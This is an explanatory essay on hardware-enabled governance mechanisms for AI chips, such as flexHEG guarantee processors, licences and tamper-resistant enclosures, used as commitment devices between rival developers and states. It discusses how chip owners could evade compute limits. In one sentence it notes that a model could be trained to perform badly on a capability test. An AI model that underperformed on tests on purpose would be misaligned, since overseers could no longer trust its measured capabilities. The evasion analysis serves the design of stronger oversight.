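# Hardware-enabled governance mechanisms as commitment devices for AI

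## The commitment problem and why AI chips are proposed as an answer

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features of an AI chip, or of the equipment around it, that report what the chip's owner does with it or limit what the owner can do. An AI chip here is a data-centre processor, also called an accelerator, for building and running AI models. Much of the early work on HEMs served export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a chip that stopped working without a valid licence would make the restriction harder to evade. The same hardware could also serve as a commitment device, which removes or penalises an actor's own future options so that others can believe the actor's promises. A government or a company could put limits on its own chips that a rival can check, which would give the rival a reason to believe a promise of restraint.

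Calls for restraint grew louder in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and the heads of several competing American firms soon backed him. China called this a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Essays and open letters can do little to ease that suspicion, because a country that intended to race could publish the same words.

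### Promises that both sides want and neither can make

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he won't pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet to prove he won't pay more, so he benefits from limiting his own options.

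The buyer uses his commitment to pressure the seller, but Schelling saw that promises also depend on the ability to bind oneself. Law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because few would lend money to a firm that no court could touch. Parties need a binding promise whenever their agreement leaves one of them an incentive to cheat, and Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way of making one.

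Four decades later, the political scientist James Fearon used this gap to explain wars. War is destructive, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that rational leaders sometimes miss it partly because of the commitment problem, in which a bargain that everyone prefers stays out of reach because at least one party would later gain by breaking it. He pictured two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer a quiet life to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. In a long relationship, the threat of later retaliation usually deters cheating, but it doesn't work here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

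Fearon's treatment of preventive war comes closer to the worry about AI. In an illustrative version of his model, two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year, and each values next year's gains at nine tenths of this year's, so the whole future is worth 10. They would have even odds in a war today, but from next year the rising state would win nine times in ten. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 1. If the declining state attacks now, it expects half of 10, less 1, which is 4. If it waits, it can get at most 1, because the rising state can offer it everything this year but will be strong enough to take everything from next year on. So it attacks, although a permanent even split would have left both better off. The rising state would willingly promise such a split, but it has no way to bind itself to the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum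 LessWrong, applies the argument to a state that is about to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor has made impossible or costly for itself to abandon, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Schelling's examples show three requirements for a commitment device. First, the other side must be able to see it, or the promiser gives up its freedom for nothing. Second, it must be hard to undo. In the house sale, the buyer bets a third party that he will not pay above a certain price, but the seller can offer that third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Third, the device must cover the conduct that matters, which is often hard to observe. A firm that cannot measure a salesman's effort, for example, pays him a commission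 on sales, even though sales only partly reflect effort.

### Two developers and two games

Take two AI developers, each of which can either restrain itself or race. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2.5 in a stag hunt | 2 |

The outcome depends on the lower left cell, the reward for racing alone. If it is 4, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives each developer one unit more than restraint whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3. If developer A publicly locks itself into restraint, developer B still races, because that gives it 4 instead of 3. A then gets 1 instead of 2, and since A could foresee this, it would never have locked itself in.

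A conditional lock does better. If A binds itself to show restraint for exactly as long as B does, B gets 3 from restraint and 2 from a race, so it chooses restraint. This works only if A learns of a breach and responds before B benefits from it. Schelling analysed a game with the same structure and concluded that if one side moves first, the other must be able to promise not to exploit it, and if both move at once, both need enforceable promises.

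Conditional locks are awkward to build because each closes only once the other has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the parties take turns, each binding a fraction of its chips at a time. Schelling recommended the same approach for two donors who will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. They pay in small instalments, so neither ever risks more than one. In strict game-theoretic terms, whoever moves last can still skip the final instalment, and doubt about that instalment can undermine the earlier ones, but little is at stake by then.

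If racing alone yields a payoff of 2.5, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Restraint is worth the risk if a developer thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to restrain itself. A visible lock on A alone is enough to secure mutual restraint, because B then gets 3 by restraining and only 2.5 by racing. A gets 3 as well. The lock can be imperfect, as long as B thinks it is at least two-thirds likely to hold.

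The Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this dilemma between countries. The model defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure by this measure, so every country cuts its safety work to the minimum. This result follows quickly from the definition of security, which leaves out disasters that would harm both countries.

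*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, once the risks of disaster are included. A state has reason to race only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But in that case, rivals have reason to attack before the project finishes, a loss of control would be catastrophic, and the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. Given these dangers, winning alone looks worse than mutual restraint.

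Both pictures may be right, at different levels of risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose capabilities can exceed a slowly rising safety threshold. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely the further the firm goes past it. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt, and the firms may settle on either. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other reacts.

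Fearon thought it far-fetched that two governments would fail at a pure stag hunt, since if both want the stag, they can just talk. That is a fair objection to spending years on special hardware. But talk settles the matter only when each side already knows what the other wants, and a developer who planned to cheat would also claim to be an honest stag hunter. Willingness to accept a hardware lock distinguishes the two, because a developer who prefers a payoff of 3 to one of 2.5 loses nothing by accepting it, while a would-be cheat loses the extra unit it hoped to win. Since neither side can observe the other's payoffs, the sensible aim is a commitment that binds both, which works in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

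### Proof, restraint and self-binding

Proposals for governance through chips often mix up three jobs: proving what one has done, restraining somebody else, and binding oneself.

Proof relies on attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity, software or activity. The device signs with a secret key that only it can use, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A typical statement would concern the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. For example, a developer might prove that it trained a model with fewer FLOP than an agreed limit without revealing the exact number.

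Such a proof covers only the past, so a developer that has stayed under the limit all year can still exceed it tomorrow. Proof can still deter violations if a penalty follows detection, and the combination then works like Schelling's bet. An early *Memo* (2024) on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the chip design that Petrie and colleagues describe, explains why the design's backers wanted more than proof backed by penalties. If a violation leads to catastrophe, punishment comes too late to matter, which was also the gunslingers' problem.

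Export controls constrain other countries. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that chips work only while they hold a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. The licensor could then restrict the customer's use of the chips, but the customer would have no assurance about how the licensor will behave. If Washington could switch off every American-designed chip in China, Beijing would have no more reason than before to believe that American laboratories will limit their own AI development, and perhaps more reason to hurry.

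Of the three, only self-binding is a commitment device in the strict sense. Petrie and colleagues use the term "binding commitment" for a set of rules that owners place on their own chips for a fixed time, cannot revoke during that time, and can show to others. The rival must be able to confirm that the rules are in place, and if the rules depend on what the rival does, applying them also requires evidence of what the rival has done.

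Self-binding schemes differ from others in who can lift the restriction. Suppose American law required a licence for every large training run and a federal agency held the signing key. The law would restrain American companies, but it would give China no commitment from the United States, because the agency could sign a new licence at any time.

### Why the chip

A promise about AI has to be tied to something physical, because people can easily copy algorithms and data, and inspectors cannot count the copies. Chips are a better target because developers need large numbers of them to train the most capable models, which is the activity that worries rivals most. As CNAS points out, the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips lies in a small number of allied countries, so few governments would have to agree to put the mechanism in every new one. A chip can also hold a cryptographic key,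 which lets it produce evidence that a rival can check from a distance. RAND, an American research institute, published HEM proposals in 2024 that were aimed at export control. The flexHEG design has the broader aim of supporting promises between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, considers whether agreements that rely on the design would be stable.

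AI chips are an imperfect answer to the commitment problem. A limit on FLOP is only a proxy for a limit on dangerous capability. Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip cannot detect intent, since searching for flaws in a computer system involves the same computation whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. They also expect their mechanisms to govern only the most computation-intensive frontier of AI, and note that a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without the mechanism. A commitment built into hardware may therefore have to lapse at some point, though it is still considerably firmer than one made in a speech.

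Little of the underlying technology is new. CNAS notes that iPhone hardware blocks applications Apple has not authorised, many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to stop cheating, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These companies are controlling their customers or protecting their own equipment. Schelling's bank vault is a closer precedent for self-binding. Its time lock keeps out even the manager, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager. CNAS warns, though, that commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. When a state binds its own chips, the attacker to plan for is the state itself, which has the chips in its own buildings and as much time as it needs.

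## How a chip could hold its owner to a promise

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, describes two mechanisms that much of the later work on HEMs builds on. Kulp and colleagues were looking for safeguards that would justify exempting a chip from American export controls. The first mechanism, offline licensing, makes a chip stop when it has no valid licence. The second, the "fixed set", limits which other chips it can exchange data with at high speed.

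### Licences and pods

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a licence is a small file with three entries: the identity number of one chip, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over a week at 1.5 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts up, it checks that the identity number is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. These checks stop an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, using it twice, or forging it. The chip then stores the serial number in protected memory and runs normally while a meter counts down the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until the owner supplies another licence.

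The meter only counts cycles, so a licensed chip can train any model its owner likes. The fixed set more directly targets the training of large models, which requires many chips to exchange data very quickly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes chips that come assembled in a pod. Each chip checks the identity of the chips connected to it and exchanges data at full speed only with members of its own pod, using a slow link for everything else. In a looser variant, each chip may connect to only a limited number of other chips, and a regulator can change the limit later.

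An attacker could get around the fixed set by compromising only a few devices, whereas evading offline licensing means tampering with every chip. Developers can split a training run between pods, let each pod train on its own share of the data, and merge the results at intervals. The compromised devices could carry those results between pods. O'Gara and colleagues also expect that new training methods requiring less communication will weaken the restriction even without tampering.

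Both mechanisms restrict a buyer. A developer could use the fixed set to restrict itself by buying only small pods and showing them to a rival, but that restriction would be permanent and would also block large jobs that the rival does not mind. A useful promise is usually narrower, such as a promise to train no model above a certain size this year.

### A second processor on the data path

FlexHEG replaces the factory-set restriction with a programmable one. Petrie and colleagues put the AI chip, its memory and a smaller guarantee processor together in a secure enclosure, a sealed housing that must withstand the owner's attempts to open it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour an "interlock", which places the guarantee processor on the only route by which data and instructions can reach the chip. From there the guarantee processor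 can read the traffic, encrypt it for particular recipients, sign statements about it, or block it.

This position means nobody has to trust the AI chip itself, whose design is usually a trade secret. If the owner declares that the chip is multiplying two particular tables of numbers, the guarantee processor can recompute a random sample of the answers and compare them with the chip's. The processor can be far weaker than the chip it checks. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 computing blocks, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of them. Encryption needs more computing power. They estimate that encrypting everything an Nvidia H100 exchanges with its neighbours over its fastest links would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's total.

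Other designs leave the chip unmodified. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) covers the whole cluster, focusing on the link between the data centre and the outside world. This approach needs far fewer devices, but a monitor on that link cannot stop the chips inside from computing, so it is better suited to proving that the owner kept a promise than to forcing the owner to keep it.

The rules on a guarantee processor must be changeable because AI changes quickly, but the owner must not be able to change them alone. Phones and laptops already accept new low-level software only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. FlexHEG extends this idea to several signers, so a device accepts an update only when, say, four of six designated parties have signed it. Choosing those parties is a political question. An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required,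 so any group that meets the threshold once could give itself permanent control.

### Counting the work

The guarantee processors prove how much computation went into a model by issuing signed receipts, each recording that a certain device contributed a certain number of FLOP to a certain result. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z to a model, their processors can combine the receipts into one that gives the total, X + Y + Z. They can then turn that receipt into another that shows only that the total was below an agreed limit. The rival receives this last receipt and learns nothing else about the model.

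Adding up the chips' counts can count the same work twice, because chips pass work back and forth. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and returns it with a count of 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. To prevent this, every guarantee processor can keep a ledger with a separate line for each chip. When data arrives with another chip's ledger, the processor copies any lines it lacks and, where both ledgers have a line for the same chip, keeps the higher figure. The first chip's ledger then has one line for 2,000 and another for 1,000, which total 3,000. A ledger covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that these chips routinely exchange.

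A developer could also evade the limit by training a model up to it, saving the model, and feeding it into a "new" run as if it were training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that either an auditor inspects the incoming data and vouches for it, or the system accepts only data that has demonstrably existed for some time. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and data had to be at least three months old, a developer that wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP would have to chain ten runs and wait a total of more than two years between them.

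An owner can also use receipts for its chips' work to prove a limit on how much other work they did. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. For example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second can do at most 2.592 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). If the owner produces receipts for 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, any hidden run on those chips can have used at most the remaining 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The guarantee processors can also certify that a chip was idle, which would shrink the remainder further.

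This calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, the capacity figure may fall short of the true maximum, because chips work faster at lower numerical precision. An H100 can do nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit integers, so a ceiling based on slower arithmetic could leave room for a good deal of hidden work. Second, the remainder accumulates. If the agreed limit is 10^24 FLOP, a remainder of 9.2 × 10^22 in any one month is too small to break it, but a secret run that used that much every month would pass the limit in the eleventh. The parties therefore have to add up the remainders over the whole life of the agreement.

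### Locking one's own chips for a year

The same ledger can be used to enforce a limit. Before an operation runs, the guarantee processor adds up the ledger entries for the work it builds on and blocks the operation if the total would exceed the limit. The processor must also do this when an owner tries to merge two earlier results. Otherwise, a developer could build a forbidden model by merging two parts that are each within the limit. When owners place such a rule on their own chips for a fixed term, it becomes a binding commitment.

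Suppose developers A and B each own 100,000 chips with guarantee processors. On 1 January, both lock their chips for 12 months under a rule that no training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP. Without the rule, either could do a run of that size in under 12 days at full speed. Each chip can provide a signed statement of the rule in force and its end date, so each developer can check the other's chips. The chips need a clock that their owners cannot set forward to end the lock early.

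If both locks end on 31 December and neither developer knows what the other will do next, each has reason to prepare for a race. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties also promise to renew well before expiry. In this example, they would renew on 1 October for another year from 1 January. If B's chips show no new lock in October, A has three months' warning while B's old lock still holds.

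No chip enforces the promise to renew, since a lock that forced its own renewal would never end. The promise can still work because B does worse by refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, B's best outcome is to race while A shows restraint, which is worth 4 to B. But if B refuses in October, A will not renew either, both locks will end on the same day, and both developers will race for a payoff of 2. Renewal gives B 3. The notice period therefore removes the option that made cheating attractive, as long as A waits to see B's renewal before completing its own. If A renews first and B then declines, A is locked for another year while B is free to race.

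A fixed term also has a drawback. If A discovers in March that B is training a larger model on chips B never locked, A's own chips will stay locked for another nine months. Shorter terms would limit that exposure but give each side less assurance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is sceptical about locking only some data centres because a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work to chips without the mechanism.

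A year is also a long time to leave software unrepaired. Petrie and Aarne warn that if nobody can revoke a device's rules, nobody can fix a security flaw in them without the owner's cooperation. A and B could avoid this problem by having their chips accept any change that both have signed. They could then make repairs, or even agree to an early release, but neither could free itself alone.

### Why "I bind if you bind" is hard to build

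A would prefer the conditional lock described earlier, which Petrie and colleagues consider difficult to implement on the device. One difficulty is that A's chips receive information about B only through messages, and A controls which messages reach them. B's chips can sign a daily statement that they are still locked, but the designers then have to decide what A's chips should do on days when none arrives.

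If messages from B stop reaching A's chips, the chips could release A from its promise, but then A could escape whenever it liked by unplugging a cable. The chips could instead keep A bound until they receive proof that B has broken its word, but B is unlikely to supply that proof, and A would stay bound while B raced. Or the chips could shut down altogether, which would give A a strong reason to deliver the messages but would also let B switch off A's chips by no longer sending messages.

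Instead, A and B can take turns locking batches of chips, as described earlier, with each showing the other signed statements for every batch it locks. All the locks can end on the same date. Batch size matters because a limit on training does very little while many chips are still unlocked. With half its chips locked, B could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run on the other half in a little over three weeks. Even 5,000 unlocked chips could do it in less than eight months.

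One chip running at full speed does about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so about 3,200 free chips are enough to reach the limit of 10^26 within the term. If each batch contains 1,000 chips, B would gain nothing by skipping the last one, since 1,000 chips can do only about a third of the limit in a year. To profit from stopping early, B would have to keep 4,000 chips free and run them without a break for more than nine months. Schelling's donors could never entirely remove the temptation to skip the final instalment, but here the parties can do so by making the batches small enough.

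This arithmetic holds only if B cannot train a model up to the limit on locked chips and then finish it on free ones. The commitment therefore needs a second rule to prevent this. Guarantee processors can encrypt a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that only named devices can read them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as a kind of logical wall around the trusted chips.

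### Why an off-switch has to be a licence

Governments may also want to be able to stop chips in an emergency. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires. The chip then needs a new message to keep working, so an owner cannot prevent the shutdown by disconnecting it. A signed "stop" message would be unreliable because the owner could block it, and the chip could not detect that it had been sent.

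Such a switch is slow. If licences last three months, the chip may run for up to three months after the authority decides to stop it, and longer if the owner has saved up spare licences. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but they would burden data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne propose sending licences to these data centres through a data diode, a link that physically can carry data only inward. Licences can also force updates if each one specifies the oldest version of the rules it works with.

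An owner is free once a binding commitment expires, whereas a chip stops working once its licence expires. A licence is therefore the stronger restraint, but it gives whoever signs it power over the owner. Petrie and colleagues propose limiting that power with a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted work that no authority could withdraw. For example, a chip with no licence might still run in a small cluster, or run models that the authorities had already approved.

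Licences can also make up for the lack of a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe a cruder arrangement for existing chips, in which the licensor renews a licence each quarter only after auditors have seen evidence that the owner kept to the rules during the previous quarter. The owner could still break the rules between renewals, and the promise would be only as reliable as the licensor's willingness to refuse renewal.

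### What a chip cannot recognise

All these rules depend on quantities that a device can measure. A guarantee processor can count FLOP and check which data went into a model, but it cannot detect intent or identify who benefits from a result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a chip would have difficulty determining whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

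It also cannot detect whether a model is complete. In a "mixture of experts", several neural networks each handle the inputs they are best at. The networks exchange little data, so a developer could train each one in a separate run below the limit and assemble them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller experts to make a weaker system, and suggest lowering the limit to account for this workaround. They also propose that developers report basic facts about their runs, so that a regulator could notice many similar runs happening at once.

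A fixed limit on computation also allows more capable models over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation, and that a developer with spare chips can use its AI systems to look for such algorithms. A limit of 10^26 FLOP will therefore permit a more capable model in December than it did in January. A rule could instead require the chip to test the model during training and stop the training if the model scores too high. But the developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues regard preventing this as a very difficult open problem.

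Some rules would rely on software that classifies a job from its pattern of activity, for instance as training or ordinary use. An owner who doesn't mind being caught can keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier fails to detect it. An owner who wants to stay hidden runs a greater risk because, as Petrie and Aarne note, the parties can store the records and re-examine them later with a better classifier. Proof about past jobs can therefore improve over time, but a lock works only if the classifier is right when the job runs.

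When a rule cannot specify a goal directly, it may still be able to require effort toward it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring developers to use a set amount of computation to supervise each model they deploy, while letting them choose the method. Developers could then no longer gain a competitive edge by cutting that computation, although the chip could not check the quality of the supervision.

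## Tamper resistance, and how soon such chips could be in use

To escape a rule on its chips, an owner can try to open the secure enclosure and cut out the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces of the attempt that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attempt as it happens and makes the device erase its keys or disable itself. Tamper response is the more demanding standard, and specialists disagree about whether chip governance needs it.

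### What a broken seal can support

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to prove past use, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. For a promise about future use, they want a device that permanently disables the AI chip before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the keys. They reason that tamper evidence deters an owner who wants to keep the benefits of the agreement while secretly breaking it, but not one who has already decided to leave and doesn't mind being caught.

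*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveys 20 governance mechanisms. It considers commercial firms, non-state groups and nation states as possible attackers, and argues for tamper-evident assurance instead of absolute tamper-proofing, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear inspectors try to detect the diversion of uranium early enough for other states to respond, because they cannot physically prevent a state from diverting it.

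Inspection works well against covert cheating. In the earlier example, two developers each have 100,000 locked chips and a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run. B would have to free about 3,200 chips to pass the limit within a year. If an inspector examines 100 of B's chips, chosen at random by serial number, and examination always reveals tampering, the inspector has a 96% chance of finding at least one freed chip. If B freed only 100 chips, the risk of discovery would be about one in ten, but those chips would do only about 3% of the forbidden run in a year. The inspector must treat any missing chip as freed, because otherwise B could avoid detection by moving the freed chips elsewhere.

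The same inspections help much less if B breaks out openly with all its chips. Once the chips are unrestricted, B needs under 12 days to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors come every three months, B could finish long before anyone sees a broken seal. Daily signed statements from the chips could help A detect the breakout sooner, because A would notice when they stopped, but A would still have less than two weeks to respond.

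A's one possible response is to open its own chips. If both sides have only tamper-evident enclosures, each can leave the agreement and see the other leave. This is close to the "I bind if you bind" promise that is so hard to program into the chip itself. It deters B if a head start of a few days or weeks is worth little, but not if B's run could cause a catastrophe or give B a lead that A could never close. Tamper evidence can therefore support promises about the future only where the other side can detect a breach and respond before the violator benefits.

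Tamper response makes the breach itself expensive, even if it is imperfect. Suppose B opens all 100,000 enclosures and one chip in ten still works afterwards. B has destroyed 90,000 chips, and the remaining 10,000 need nearly four months to reach the limit. If only one in a hundred survives, the remaining 1,000 cannot reach it within the year. Ansari's case against absolute tamper-proofing therefore doesn't really count against tamper response, which can make a commitment binding by destroying enough chips that breaking it isn't worthwhile.

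However, B can practise, because it owns 100,000 nearly identical devices and a method that opens one safely will probably open most of the others. B might wreck a few hundred chips while it learns and then unlock nearly all the rest. A low survival rate in early tests would therefore be poor evidence of how many chips a determined state could unlock with a year to work on the problem.

Owners who keep their word can also lose chips to tamper response. If one enclosure in a thousand were triggered by accident each year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose 100 good ones annually. Petrie and Aarne therefore list a low rate of false alarms among their design goals. They also want either enclosures that allow regular maintenance or clusters that can keep working when some of their hardware fails.

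### Four ways to add the mechanism

Petrie and Aarne compare four methods of giving AI chips these functions. The four methods differ mainly in how much the chip's manufacturer has to do and how easily the owner could defeat the functions.

| Version | What changes | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrated** | The maker builds the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Takes years and cannot help existing chips |
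| **Retrofitted** | Someone adds separate parts to finished hardware | Faster, with less reliance on the chip's maker | Easier to detach from the chip |
| **Firmware** | The maker of a component updates its built-in code | Needs no new hardware | Relies on the limited security already in the device |
| **Software** | Programs run on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips | Outsiders can write it themselves | Owners can easily modify or replace it |

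The integrated version is the strongest because signals that stay inside a chip are hard to intercept or alter. Integration also makes it harder to divert chips from the factory before anyone has added the guarantee processor. But it requires the manufacturer's help, and manufacturers guard their designs closely. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years.

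The older chips would then still be in use. An analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which Petrie and Aarne rely on, suggests that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched. Adding the time needed to launch the new chips gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work. If they started now, the new chips would displace the old ones between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. A slowdown in chip purchases would lengthen the wait, because the older chips would remain a significant share of the total for longer.

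Ansari cites a similar estimate from Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for sufficiently wide deployment. Onni Aarne helped produce both estimates, so their agreement is only weak support for either. Ansari also points out that the delay overlaps with a few countries' dominance of advanced chipmaking, which may not last.

Retrofitting could avoid some of the delay. The most promising part to replace is the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the network and so already handles much of the traffic that a guarantee processor needs to monitor. Petrie and Aarne think outside engineers may be able to build a modified version without the chipmaker's help. Retrofits would also suit countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips, since an agreement that covered only the latest American hardware would leave out much of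 what they use.

A firmware update could bring the audited licences described earlier to existing chips, and is probably the quickest way to build any restriction on future use into them. However, Petrie and Aarne warned in April 2025 that the secure start-up checks on current devices do not fully withstand physical attacks. The company that made the component would also have to sign the update, and outside auditors would struggle to confirm what the code does on a proprietary chip.

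Software is best suited to proving what a chip has run. It can use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that produces hard-to-fake evidence of which program it is running. This could give a rival a credible record of past training, but it doesn't give the owner a strong way to restrict future use.

### What the hardware may cost

The flexHEG design also has to keep its extra cost within what a developer would accept. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that the limit is 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if there is high-level support for it. For a $10 billion data centre, those limits are $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. These are budgets for the design to meet, and the actual cost won't be known until someone builds the hardware. The 20% limit would presumably apply to an agreement between rival states,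 since their leaders would already have decided that restraint was worth paying for.

The added transistors are unlikely to be the main expense. Ansari describes another design by Petrie that scatters small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks a licence and controls some essential function. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but no single sealed boundary protects them all.

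FlexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but it is also a single point of failure, and all the chip's traffic has to pass through it. Ansari calls the resulting loss of speed an open engineering question. Petrie and Aarne want the effect on the chip's connections to be minimal, but only measurements on a working device under a real training load could show whether it is.

### The 2027 goal and what exists now

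Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They chose the date because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still use the same buildings and equipment. Even in April 2025, when they set the goal, integrated hardware could have been ready in time only at the faster end of their estimate.

A year later, Ansari rated chips that count their own FLOP, including flexHEG, as still "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. That is the third of four ratings on Ansari's scale, after "currently deployable" and "near-term" and before "speculative". With 2027 less than a month away, the full flexHEG design is very unlikely to meet its goal, though a partial version in firmware or retrofitted parts has a better chance.

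The tools that Ansari rates as deployable mostly observe chips from outside. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who rents which chips and for how long, but these don't cover a developer's own data centres. Electricity meters can show that a large cluster is running, but Ansari found no published study of how often power readings from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, would be mistaken for those from AI training.

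Software that classifies jobs has a better record, having identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari considers it deployable where the owner cooperates, but only near-term where the owner may try to deceive it, because no one has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. A commitment between rivals has to work in the second case. Identity checks on cloud customers are also near-term, mainly because a customer can spread its work across several providers.

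Ansari places the three mechanisms that treaties need most among the least mature: metering on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP and data traffic, which makes them the cheapest starting point for a meter. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware. Ansari would use such counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for agreements that need more assurance.

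Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the flexHEG reports, and Petrie and Aarne refer to a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that would provide a credible record of a model's training. These projects concern evidence about what a chip is doing or has done, which is useful groundwork for a binding commitment. A developer could not yet use them to lock its chips for a year.

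### Location checks

The mechanism closest to widespread use has the much simpler task of checking where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 300 km away.

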